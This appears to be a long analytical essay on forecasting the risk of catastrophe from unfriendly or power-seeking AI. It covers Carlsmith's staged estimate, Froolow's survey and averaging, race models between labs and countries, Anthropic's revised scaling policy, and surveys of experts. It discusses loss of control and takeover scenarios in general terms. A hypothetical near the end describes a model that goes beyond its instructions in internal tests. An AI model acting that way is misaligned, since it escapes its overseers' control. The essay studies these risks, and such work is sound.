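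Yudkowsky blamed three mistakes. When people estimate the probability of a later stage, they forget to assume that the earlier stages have happened, or they assume it but don't revise their estimates enough. They overlook other ways of reaching the outcome. They also avoid probabilities near 0 or 100 per cent, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by listing more stages.

The failure to change one's mind enough is the hardest to notice, and an invented example shows how much it matters. Suppose AI progress might be sudden or gradual, with an even chance of each. If it is sudden, each of five stages towards disaster has an 80 per cent chance, and if it is gradual, each has a 20 per cent chance. Considered alone, every stage has a probability of 50 per cent, and five of those multiply to about 3 per cent. The correct total is the average of the two cases:

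0.5 × 0.8⁵ + 0.5 × 0.2⁵ ≈ 16 per cent.

The difference arises because each stage that happens is evidence that progress is sudden, which makes the next stage more likely. After the first stage, the probability of the second is 68 per cent. A forecaster who still uses 50 per cent for each later stage multiplies correctly but with the wrong inputs. Carlsmith's premises could easily be linked in this way, since a sudden jump in ability would make it harder both to test a system's goals beforehand and to contain it afterwards.

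Yudkowsky also called a calculation by the programmer Jeff Kaufman "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work for him. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) he replied that he had made each figure conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, and that he saw only one serious route from freezing to revival. He had also wanted cryonics to work, so he had no motive to add obstacles. He conceded that it is really hard to imagine having seen several surprising things happen, and that an early version of his model had included too many vague "other" ways to fail.

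Kaufman argued more broadly that the method usually beats guessing the final number directly. He thought it worked much better for businesses, which predict how many visitors to a website will buy something by estimating how many continue at each step. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used the approach all the time. Silver's article is also weak evidence against the method, because a single surprise doesn't show that a low forecast was wrong. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* accepts that Silver may have been right to give Trump a low chance in advance, but faults him for still giving each of the last two stages a 50% chance if Trump passed the first four.

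The multiplication rule is a theorem, so the word "fallacy" is too strong. Yudkowsky warns about the numbers people put into the rule. One way to test those numbers is to repeat the estimate with fewer stages. Carlsmith did this in an appendix, where three premises at 65, 35 and 20 per cent again give about 5 per cent. He thought the check helped only a little, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises and had tried to make his answers consistent.

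### Other routes to the same outcome

A chain of premises covers only one route to disaster. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post introducing Carlsmith's work, pointed out that he treated the chance of his six-premise scenario as roughly the chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI. The catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises were false. For example, a scientist might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore called his 5 per cent a lower bound and said he would add a percentage point or two for such cases. The bound holds only for someone who accepts the probabilities he gave the six premises, because someone who thinks they are too high could end up below 5 per cent even after adding other routes.

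If two routes can't both happen, their probabilities add. If they can, the sum counts the overlap twice, and it has to come off:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, shows how much the other routes can matter. Assuming that somebody develops AGI by 2070, it puts the risk of existential catastrophe through loss of control at about 6 per cent. Other AGI-related catastrophes add about 6 points, for a total of 12 per cent. Some of those added points may come from misuse, which a forecast of misalignment would leave out.

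Adding the probabilities of separate routes can mislead as badly as multiplying those of successive stages. The forum writer TFD described this error in *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*. Suppose ten separate routes to disaster each have a true probability of 1 per cent, and a cautious person rounds each up to 5. The total rises from 10 to 50 per cent, although no single estimate looks far too high. TFD rarely saw anyone write out such a sum. More often, people say that there are many ways for things to go wrong and leave the listener to imagine a large total.

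### Uncertain inputs and the choice of average

Carlsmith gave each premise a single figure. Froolow, a forum writer with a background in health economics, thought this hid something important. Froolow's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* was an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund put the risk of catastrophe at about 15 per cent if somebody builds AGI, and said a figure of 3 per cent would make it change direction.

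Froolow surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, using questions based on Carlsmith's premises. Froolow made the questions conditional on somebody inventing AGI, dropped the 2070 deadline and left out disasters that people deliberately order an AI to cause. Multiplying the average answers gave a risk of 18.7 per cent, while the average was 23.2 per cent when Froolow asked for the overall risk directly. Among the 14 people who considered themselves at least marginally expert, multiplying gave 29.6 per cent and asking directly gave 39.1 per cent. Both gaps are in the direction Yudkowsky warned about, but multiplying group averages can also produce a gap if the same people are pessimistic at every stage.

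Froolow then used a method from a 2018 paper on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans have seen no sign of alien civilisations. A computer drew one respondent's answer at random for each stage, multiplied the answers and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the runs gave a risk below 3 per cent, and around 5 per cent of them gave a risk of 50 per cent or more.

The lopsidedness comes from multiplying the probabilities of the stages. Four stages at 60 per cent each give a total of 13 per cent. A fifth stage at 10 per cent would reduce that to about 1 per cent, but a fifth stage at 100 per cent would leave it at 13. One optimistic answer can therefore bring the total close to zero, and no pessimistic answer later in the chain can raise it again.

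Froolow reported a headline risk of 1.6 per cent, less than a tenth of the 18.7 per cent obtained by simple multiplication. The headline is so low because Froolow summarised the simulated risks with a geometric mean. The random draws cannot explain the drop, because when each input is drawn independently, the ordinary average of the products should settle at the product of the averages, which was 18.7 per cent. Froolow put the ordinary average of the simulated risks at perhaps 15 per cent, and a critic quoted 9.65 per cent from the results. These two figures disagree, but both are far above 1.6 per cent.

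The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product. If two equally credible models give risks of 0.1 and 50 per cent, the ordinary average is 25 per cent and the geometric mean is 2.2 per cent. Froolow took the geometric mean of the odds and converted the result back into a probability, which gives 3.1 per cent in this example.

A bettor needs the ordinary average. A ticket that pays $100 if disaster happens is worth 10 cents if the optimistic model is right and $50 if the pessimistic one is, so with an even chance of each it is worth about $25. Suppose a bookmaker prices such tickets by the geometric mean and sells 1,000 of them, on separate events, for $2.20 each. If each model is right about half of the time, the bookmaker collects $2,200 and can expect to pay out about $25,000.

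Critics of the essay objected for this reason. The Future Fund had asked for subjective probabilities in the sense of fair betting odds, and by that standard the survey gave no reason to go below 3 per cent. One critic imagined a fair coin that decides which of two biased coins to flip next, one landing heads 99 per cent of the time and the other 1 per cent. The chance of heads on the second flip is 50 per cent. But the geometric mean of the two probabilities is 9.9 per cent for heads and also 9.9 per cent for tails, which is incoherent because the chances of heads and tails must add up to 100 per cent. Averaging the odds gives the correct 50 per cent here, but it still gives the wrong price in less symmetrical cases, such as the ticket worth $25.

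Some forecasters recommend the geometric mean of odds for combining several people's opinions about the same question. Froolow's data came from a survey of opinions, so a forecaster could reasonably use this mean to settle on one figure for each stage. But it is unsuitable once those figures represent the forecaster's own uncertainty about which world they live in, because bets on that uncertainty pay out according to the ordinary average.

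Froolow cared less about the headline estimate than about the spread of possible risks, and advised funders to find out whether they live in a low-risk or a high-risk world. That advice holds despite the criticism. If the risk is either 0.1 or 50 per cent, research that shows which is correct could save enormous sums on precautions or justify much stronger ones. But the spread matters only if someone can learn which case is real or act differently in each. Otherwise, an even chance of a 1 or 19 per cent risk is equivalent to an even chance of a 9.9 or 10.1 per cent risk, since both amount to 10 per cent.

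Froolow's random draws also combine one person's answer about alignment with another person's answer about containment, which Froolow acknowledges is a weakness. If the two questions are linked, this breaks the link, and the average is wrong for the same reason as in the example of sudden and gradual progress.

### How small the number can be

In 2015, users of an online calculator could enter how likely they thought dangerous superintelligence was within a century, but the lowest option was 0.01 per cent. Some people complained that they wanted to enter one in a million or less. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied that hardly anyone is entitled to that much confidence about future technology.

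He began with experiments on true-or-false questions. People who said they were 99 per cent sure of an answer were wrong about 20 per cent of the time, and people who claimed only a one-in-a-million chance of error were wrong about 5 per cent of the time. To justify the one-in-a-million claim for technological forecasts, a forecaster would have to make a million of them with only one mistake. At 25 to a page, they would fill about 27 books as long as *War and Peace*. Even experts have a poor record of predicting what technology won't do. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that man would not fly for fifty years, and they flew in 1903.

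Alexander also broke estimates into parts to catch overconfidence. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that human intelligence is mostly a scaled-up version of a rat's, and a 10 per cent chance that researchers can build something as clever as a rat this century. That route alone gives a 1 per cent chance of human-level AI. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million has in effect rejected this route and every similar one, perhaps without having considered any of them.

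The best reply is that tiny probabilities are often correct. A particular lottery ticket can have less than a one-in-a-million chance of winning, because millions of other tickets are just as likely to win. The experiments used questions with two possible answers, whereas a detailed story about AI destroying humanity may be one of a vast number of possible futures. Alexander accepted the point about lotteries, and Carlsmith had a similar doubt about his own scenario, which felt like "a very specific way things could go".

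The reply works only if the sceptic can show that the event resembles a single ticket. A lottery has a known number of tickets and a fair draw, but nobody has an agreed list of possible AI futures or a reason to consider them equally likely. Counting possible futures has the same defect as counting possible minds in the dispute over the Scary Idea, because people don't pick either at random. Even a sceptic whose argument seems sound has to allow for a mistake in it. A 1 per cent chance that the argument fails, combined with a 1 per cent risk if it does, gives a total risk of at least one in 10,000.

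Alexander makes a strong case against an estimate of one in a million, but his argument gives no reason to prefer 10 per cent to 1 per cent. It applies equally to anyone who is 99.9999 per cent sure that the first powerful AI will be unfriendly.

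## Which project finishes first, and how safe its system is

To put a number on the danger from several competing projects, a forecaster needs two figures for each: the chance that it finishes first, and the chance that its AI is unfriendly if it does. Multiplying the two gives that project's share of the risk. The shares add up to the probability that the first AI is unfriendly:

P(first AI is unfriendly) = sum over all projects of P(project is first) × P(its AI is unfriendly | project is first).

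Suppose three projects, Birch, Cedar and Elm, are in the race, and one of them is certain to succeed.

| Project | Chance of being first | Chance of an unfriendly AI if first | Share of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birch | 50% | 10% | 5 points |
| Cedar | 30% | 20% | 6 points |
| Elm | 20% | 40% | 8 points |
| Total | 100% | | 19% |

Elm is the least likely to finish first but contributes 42 per cent of the risk that the first AI is unfriendly. Halving the probability that Elm's system is unfriendly would lower the total risk by 4 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the same change to the favourite.

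### "If we do not build it, someone less careful will"

People who fear unfriendly AI and build AI anyway often defend themselves this way, and the sum shows when they are right. Suppose a careful newcomer, Willow, joins the race. It has a 20 per cent chance of winning and an unfriendly rate of only 5 per cent. If it takes its chance of winning from the other three in proportion, they keep 80 per cent between them, and the total risk is

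0.8 × 19% + 0.2 × 5% = 16.2%.

So Willow's entry lowers the total risk by 2.8 points. The size of the reduction depends on which projects lose probability to Willow. If Willow takes its 20 points of probability entirely from Elm, the total risk falls to 12 per cent, but if it takes them all from Birch, the total is still 18 per cent.

This calculation assumes that Willow's entry does not change how the other projects behave. With a fourth competitor, they may hurry and test less. If each of their unfriendly rates rises by 3.5 percentage points, the benefit of Willow's entry is gone, and any larger rise makes the entry harmful. If Willow's chance of winning were 5 per cent instead of 20, a rise of more than about three-quarters of a point would be enough to make its entry harmful, because Willow would still put pressure on its rivals but would rarely win in their place.

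Willow could also make its rivals safer by developing safety methods that they copy. If their rates fall by 2 points each, the total drops to 14.6 per cent. A company that enters the race for safety reasons is betting that its influence on the others is helpful, or at least not very harmful.

A project that is already racing can use the same sum to decide whether to quit. If Birch leaves and the others divide its chance of winning in proportion to their own, the total rises from 19 to 28 per cent. If Elm leaves, it falls to about 14 per cent. Although Cedar is more careful than Elm, the total would also fall slightly if Cedar left, to 18.6 per cent, because Birch would then be the most likely winner. Cedar's staff therefore need to compare their project with the average of those that would take its place, rather than with the worst of them.

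Elm's staff may well use the argument too. Each project judges its own safety, and all three can believe that they are the most careful, although at most one is. The argument also depends on the assumption that some project will finish. If a project's departure would delay everyone or make a ban easier to negotiate, staying has a downside that the calculation omits.

### Why the two figures are linked

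A project can often move faster by testing less, which raises both its chance of finishing first and the chance that its AI is unfriendly. The project that finishes first is therefore likely to have taken more risks than a typical competitor.

Suppose nobody knows whether a project will be careful or hasty, and the chances are even. If it is careful, it has a 10 per cent chance of finishing first, and a 5 per cent chance that its system is unfriendly if it does. If it is hasty, those chances are 30 and 40 per cent. The probability that it builds unfriendly AI first is then 6.25 per cent, the average of 0.5 per cent in the careful case and 12 per cent in the hasty case. Multiplying its average chance of finishing first (20 per cent) by the average chance that its system is unfriendly (22.5 per cent) gives only 4.5 per cent. This is too low because the project is hasty in three-quarters of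 the cases where it finishes first, which raises the chance that a winning system is unfriendly to about 31 per cent.

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) described realising that he did not yet know how to build a safe AI and had to stop. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, replied in the comments that solving friendliness would probably take longer than building the first powerful AGI. He argued that Yudkowsky's group was unlikely to finish first because it was one small team among many, was attempting a harder version of the problem, and had ruled out some of the available methods. He added that if the group didn't finish first, its work was unlikely to affect the future of humanity. Legg wanted to make the first powerful AGI as safe as possible, even if that meant a machine that would "only probably kill us" instead of one that almost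 certainly would.

Yudkowsky answered that researchers could not add friendliness to a finished AI as a module. He thought that those who watched their rivals would never see how hard the problem was. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, added that there was no point in finishing sooner with a plan that would not lead to a good outcome. But he allowed that a design with a known 1 per cent chance of working would be worth using if doom was otherwise 99.9 per cent certain, which puts him closer to Legg's view than his first remark suggests.

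Carl Shulman, who later helped to build a mathematical model of the problem, thought it could be right to drop some precautions in order to beat a more reckless rival, but warned that people go wrong when they apply this reasoning in a biased way. For example, a project might have a 20 per cent chance of winning and a 5 per cent unfriendly rate, while its staff believe that their rivals' rate is 40 per cent. They would then estimate the total risk at 33 per cent. If testing less would double their chance of winning but raise their own rate to 15 per cent, they would expect the total to fall to 30 per cent. But if they have overestimated their rivals' rate and it is really 15 per cent, testing less would raise the total from 13 to 15 per cent.

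A commenter called Yvain suggested that a project should keep working on friendliness for as long as it could still beat the others. This is sensible advice for a project that knows how far ahead it is, but one that misjudges its lead either stops its safety work too early or finishes after a rival.

### A race between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing teams would give up if each acted in its own interest. Each of *n* teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability equal to that team's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Capability mostly decides the race when μ is large, but a team can gain a lot by lowering its safety level when μ is small.

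A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The calculation is simplest if no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, its chance of winning goes up by that amount divided by μ. Each extra win is worth *s* × *e*, because it replaces a rival's success with the team's own. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of *n*, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when

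*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*),

with full safety if the right-hand side is 1 or more. Two bitter enemies with a μ of 1.5 each choose a safety level of 0.75, so the chance of a disaster is 25 per cent. Each still has a 50 per cent chance of winning, exactly as if both had taken every precaution.

Their other two cases give the teams more information. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the largest risks to make up for their weakness. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team wins, and its safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. It uses its lead to pay for safety, and a narrow lead doesn't pay for much. With μ at 1.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

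| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

Less enmity makes every case safer, and in this table so do fewer teams. Surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about their position, because they can't tell whether a shortcut would win the race or spoil a victory they would have had anyway. More information doesn't always reduce safety further. At an enmity of 0.5, the teams in the table are slightly safer when they know everyone's capability than when each knows only its own.

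More teams can also lower the risk in one situation, when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than to beat one. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3 per cent to about 1 per cent.

In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real AI research was close to the case of complete ignorance, because people knew their own resources but not how hard AI was or which method would work. Companies now compare their models on public tests, which moves them towards the riskier cases, where projects know more. Still, nobody can tell from a ranking of today's models how far a company is from building superintelligence.

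The model can also be used to test Legg's worry. Suppose one of the two enemies in the first example takes every precaution while the other stays at a safety level of 0.75. The careful team's chance of winning falls from 50 to 35 per cent, so Legg was right that caution makes it less likely to win. But the chance of disaster also falls, from 25 to 16 per cent, because the careful team's wins are now completely safe. If the rival can see that the careful team will not lower its safety level, its best reply is to raise its own to about 0.9, which reduces the risk of disaster to about 6 per cent. A team that cared only about avoiding disaster would sacrifice its chance of winning in this way, but a team with an enmity of 1 would not, since it cares just as much about keeping its rival from winning.

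All of this depends on the generous assumption that any team can make its AI perfectly safe by giving up some speed. If nobody knows how to make a powerful AI friendly, a careful team loses races and gains little safety. The teams in the model also know exactly how much risk they are taking. Real teams may differ mainly in how dangerous they think their system is, and an optimistic team will cut corners without believing it is taking a risk.

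### A race between two countries

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) simplified the choice further in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation. Two countries each decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to develop AGI at a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to develop it receives a benefit *A*, and the other receives a benefit *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of being first is *x*, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger of catastrophe.

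Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 25 per cent. A country can then expect these payoffs:

| The country's choice and its rival's | If the cost *c* is 1 | If the cost *c* is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the normal pace | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates, the rival doesn't | 7 | 5 |
| It keeps the normal pace, the rival accelerates | 3 | 1 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |

With a cost of 1, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, so both accelerate and receive 5, although they could have had 6. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With a cost of 3, neither country wants to accelerate first, but each would still do so if it expected the other to. Economists call this a coordination game. The dividing line is

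(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) = *c*.

The left side is the increase in a country's expected benefit from accelerating alone, which is 2 in the example. If *c* is smaller than this, the countries are in the dilemma, and if it is larger, they can cooperate as long as they trust each other. Abraham and colleagues therefore strongly emphasize ways for the United States and China to verify each other's actions.

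In the coordination game, a country races out of fear because its rival's acceleration alone creates the full danger, and its own adds nothing. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption could be wrong. If the danger lowers a country's payoff by 3 when one country accelerates and by 6 when both do, a country facing an accelerating rival gets 1 by keeping the normal pace and 0 by accelerating too, so racing is a mistake even if it is sure its rival will race.

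Another simplification makes the RAND model a poor test of the "someone else will" argument. Both countries incur *c* if either accelerates, even if the careful one finishes first. A country's victory therefore makes nobody safer, and it wants to be first only for the benefits. In the sum over projects, a careful winner has its own low probability of building unfriendly AI, which is the reason to want it to win.

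Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly, with a probability *p* in each round that AGI does not arrive. Until it does, both earn ordinary returns from AI. Suppose each country has to commit to one pace until AGI arrives, with the same cost of 1 that produced the dilemma. If *p* is 90 per cent, both can keep to the normal pace if it earns each of them at least about 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone would. If *p* is 50 per cent, the normal pace has to earn at least 1 more. Cooperation therefore becomes harder as AGI seems closer, which is when it would be most useful.

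In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) dispute that the benefits and the danger are separate quantities. They consider a race to artificial superintelligence in which the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the country that built it if that country lost control. Rivals who saw the advantage coming would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. Believing that the winner would gain such an advantage therefore makes both *A* and *c* large, so each country prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to.

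Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely a loss of control is. A government that thinks its engineers can control anything they build could accept the paper's reasoning about military power and still dismiss that danger, although it would have to consider the risk of war. The RAND model assumes that both countries know *c* and agree on it, so its results may not hold if they disagree about the danger. If one government puts *c* at 1 and the other puts it at 3, the first will accelerate regardless, and the second will then accelerate too.

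### Evidence about who will be first

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, combines more than 50 tests into an index of how capable language models are. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and from then until June 2026, 17 models held the top position, for a median of about seven weeks each.

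The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* says the lead "changed hands 17 times", which makes the contest between companies look more volatile than it is. Epoch AI counts changes in the leading model, and the new leader often comes from the same company as the old one. OpenAI, for example, led for 194 days without a break, first with o1-mini for 96 days and then with o1 for 98. Epoch also counts a change whenever a model beats the top score, even if the difference is well within the margin of error. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 to 161.0.

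A forecaster could start from the share of time each company has spent in the lead. OpenAI held five of the six longest leads. Those five total 665 days, more than half of the period since March 2023, but GPT-4 alone accounts for more than half of those days. The other four cover a little over a third of the period since February 2024, and OpenAI's shorter leads would add to that. These figures are enough to justify a substantial probability for OpenAI and to rule out near-certainty for anyone, but not to determine whether OpenAI's chance of being first is 40 or 60 per cent.

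The capability gap between countries is larger than the gap between companies. According to Epoch AI, American developers have made every leading model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of seven. The strongest Chinese model in Epoch's mid-2026 data, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, scored about the same as a model Google had released six months earlier. An American project is therefore the clear favourite to finish first, but a lead of a few months is decisive only if the leader can act on it before the follower catches up.

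Past rankings may also be a poor guide to which project finishes first. The index covers only released models, and a project might win with a system it never releases. If AI systems take over most AI research, a small lead could grow quickly instead of disappearing in seven weeks.

Forecasting questions have similar limits. A question about which company will top a named index at the end of next year has a clear answer, and people who do well on such questions have shown some skill at judging the competitors. But the company that leads on that date may not build the first AI able to shape the future. To estimate which company will, a forecaster also has to judge when that AI will arrive and how often the leader at the time would win, and short-run questions don't test those judgements.

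Any list of known projects is also incomplete. Lone enthusiasts who claim to be close to AGI hardly affect the total. If 10,000 of them each have a one-in-ten-million chance of winning, their combined chance is only 0.1 per cent. A secret government programme or a company that publishes nothing is a more serious possibility. Katzke and Futerman think that a superintelligence project would need so much that only well-resourced states could run one, and that hiding it would probably be impossible. That is a good reason to give unknown projects a small share, unless someone finds a method that needs far fewer resources. Even a small share can matter, since an unknown project gets no outside scrutiny. If one has a 5 per cent chance of winning, and a 50 per cent chance of producing unfriendly AI if it wins, adding it to Birch, Cedar and Elm raises the total from 19 to about 21 per cent.

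### Evidence that rivalry changes safety choices

The models show how competition could reduce safety, but whether it does in practice depends on what companies do. The clearest evidence comes from Anthropic, which explained its reasoning. In earlier versions of its safety policy, the company promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Anthropic replaced that promise in February 2026. One of its executives told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

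The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains the "someone else will" argument in almost the same form as the sum over projects. Anthropic wrote that the risk to society depends on all developers together, and that if one of them paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful ones would lose their chance to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

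An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do about "highly capable" models, roughly those that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make that argument, it will delay until it matches their safety. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay. The appendix doesn't commit Anthropic to delaying if a careless competitor is close behind.

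This is close to what Armstrong and colleagues found for teams that know each other's capabilities, where the leader is only as safe as its lead allows. Leads on Epoch's index have mostly lasted weeks or a few months, so a leader is likely to have a careless competitor close behind, and Anthropic has kept its freedom to continue in that case. Its promise to match careful competitors fits the RAND coordination game, since it will hold back if it can see that everyone else is doing so. If every company adopted the same policy and none could verify the others' safety, they might all carry on while each waited for proof. By July 2026 Anthropic had revised the policy four more times and still kept an appendix on competitors.

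The policy is strong evidence that Anthropic considers its rivals when it decides what to promise. It is weaker evidence of what the company would otherwise have done, because a company that wants to loosen a burdensome promise has a reason to blame the competition. Anthropic is also judging its own case. Its argument holds if its unfriendly rate is well below the average of the companies that would take its place, and if its presence doesn't make them much more reckless. Outsiders can't check either condition from the policy.

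An act of restraint would be evidence that competition doesn't always override caution, but it would be just as hard to interpret. Suppose a company with close rivals cancels the release of a model because internal tests show that it goes beyond its instructions. Customers don't want such a model either, so the company would also have a commercial reason to hold it back. The company could also go on developing the model's successor, in which case its chance of being first would barely change.

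This kind of evidence is little help in estimating the 3.5 points that determine whether Willow should enter the race. To estimate the effect of rivalry on Anthropic's unfriendly rate, a forecaster would need to know how much more testing the company would do without competitors. But Anthropic has had competitors for as long as its models have been dangerous enough for the answer to matter.

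## The figures that experts, forecasters and AI models give

A forecaster who cannot estimate how much danger a particular project adds can still consult others' estimates of the overall danger. Several groups have asked AI researchers, superforecasters and, more recently, AI models for these estimates. Typical answers range from less than 1 per cent to about 10 per cent. Much of the difference comes from how the question was worded and who agreed to answer it.

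### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting, ran the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 experts, most of them specialists in particular global risks, and 80 superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate short-run forecasts. Participants estimated the chance of various disasters, wrote down their reasons and could earn money by persuading each other. Few changed their minds, according to the institute's summary, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

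The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. The two groups' estimates for nuclear war were much closer.

The superforecasters' own answers varied at least as much depending on which event they were asked about. They gave a 2.13 per cent chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, almost six times their figure for extinction. They put the chance of extinction by 2030 at one in a million. When the institute asked them to assume that somebody develops AGI or similarly transformative AI by 2070, their figure for extinction by 2100 more than quadrupled, to at least 1.5 per cent. Someone who quotes "the superforecasters' estimate" without naming the event could therefore mean anything from 0.0001 to about 2 per cent.

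Some of the disagreement may come from people's general outlook on danger rather than their views on AI, since those who gave AI a high risk also tended to give high risks for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. The institute also found that the forecasters who best predicted other participants' answers gave lower estimates of risk from every source. It is testing whether that skill is an early sign of reliable long-range forecasting. So far the result is only weak evidence for the lower numbers, because a person can be good at judging opinions without being good at judging AI.

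### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals or at leading conferences. The main question about this risk set no deadline and asked how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The middle 90 per cent of answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent.

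AI Impacts repeated the question in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median was now 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article. A quarter of the researchers answered 1 per cent or less and a quarter answered 25 per cent or more, according to the commentator Richard Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* The researchers answered before the AI incidents of 2026, so the survey can't show whether those incidents changed anyone's mind.

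The median doubled in 14 months, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. This can happen when people answer in round numbers. Suppose 51 out of 100 people answer 5 per cent or less and the other 49 answer 10 per cent or more, so that the median is 5 per cent. If two people move from 5 to 10, the median jumps to 10, while the mean rises by a tenth of a percentage point. Researchers' views probably shifted more than that, but the two medians alone are not enough to tell how much.

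The median is the middle researcher's answer, so it stays the same if the most worried people raise their answers from 50 to 90 per cent. The mean is the probability that someone should use for betting if they consider every respondent equally likely to be right. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* called the 2023 median of 5 per cent the mean, although the mean was more than three times as high.

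Journalists and companies ran smaller polls in autumn 2026. Cybernews, a technology news site, surveyed 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten gave at least a 10 per cent chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century. In November the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the most pessimistic answers, 60 to 80 per cent, came from three mathematics professors in Gothenburg. Others called the risk low and the evidence for a catastrophe very weak. Another group thought that people know far too little to give any estimate, and a median leaves them out.

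### The 2026 panel and the AI forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute now also questions a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked them how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. The institute gave the panel two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these medians for the experts:

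| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures are conditional, so calculating an overall risk requires a probability for each scenario. For example, if rapid progress has a 30 per cent chance and slow progress is the only alternative, the overall risk by 2100 is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2%, or 4.4 per cent. The institute says rapid progress increases the risk roughly fivefold. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold.

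The panel also estimated the chance of a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave 62 per cent, the median superforecaster 70 per cent and the public 35 per cent. The low probabilities of extinction that superforecasters gave in 2022 are therefore consistent with a belief that AI will do serious harm but that people will stop it from getting much worse. Some of the 2026 panel reasoned this way, expecting accidents to lead to protective laws before a tenth of humanity could die.

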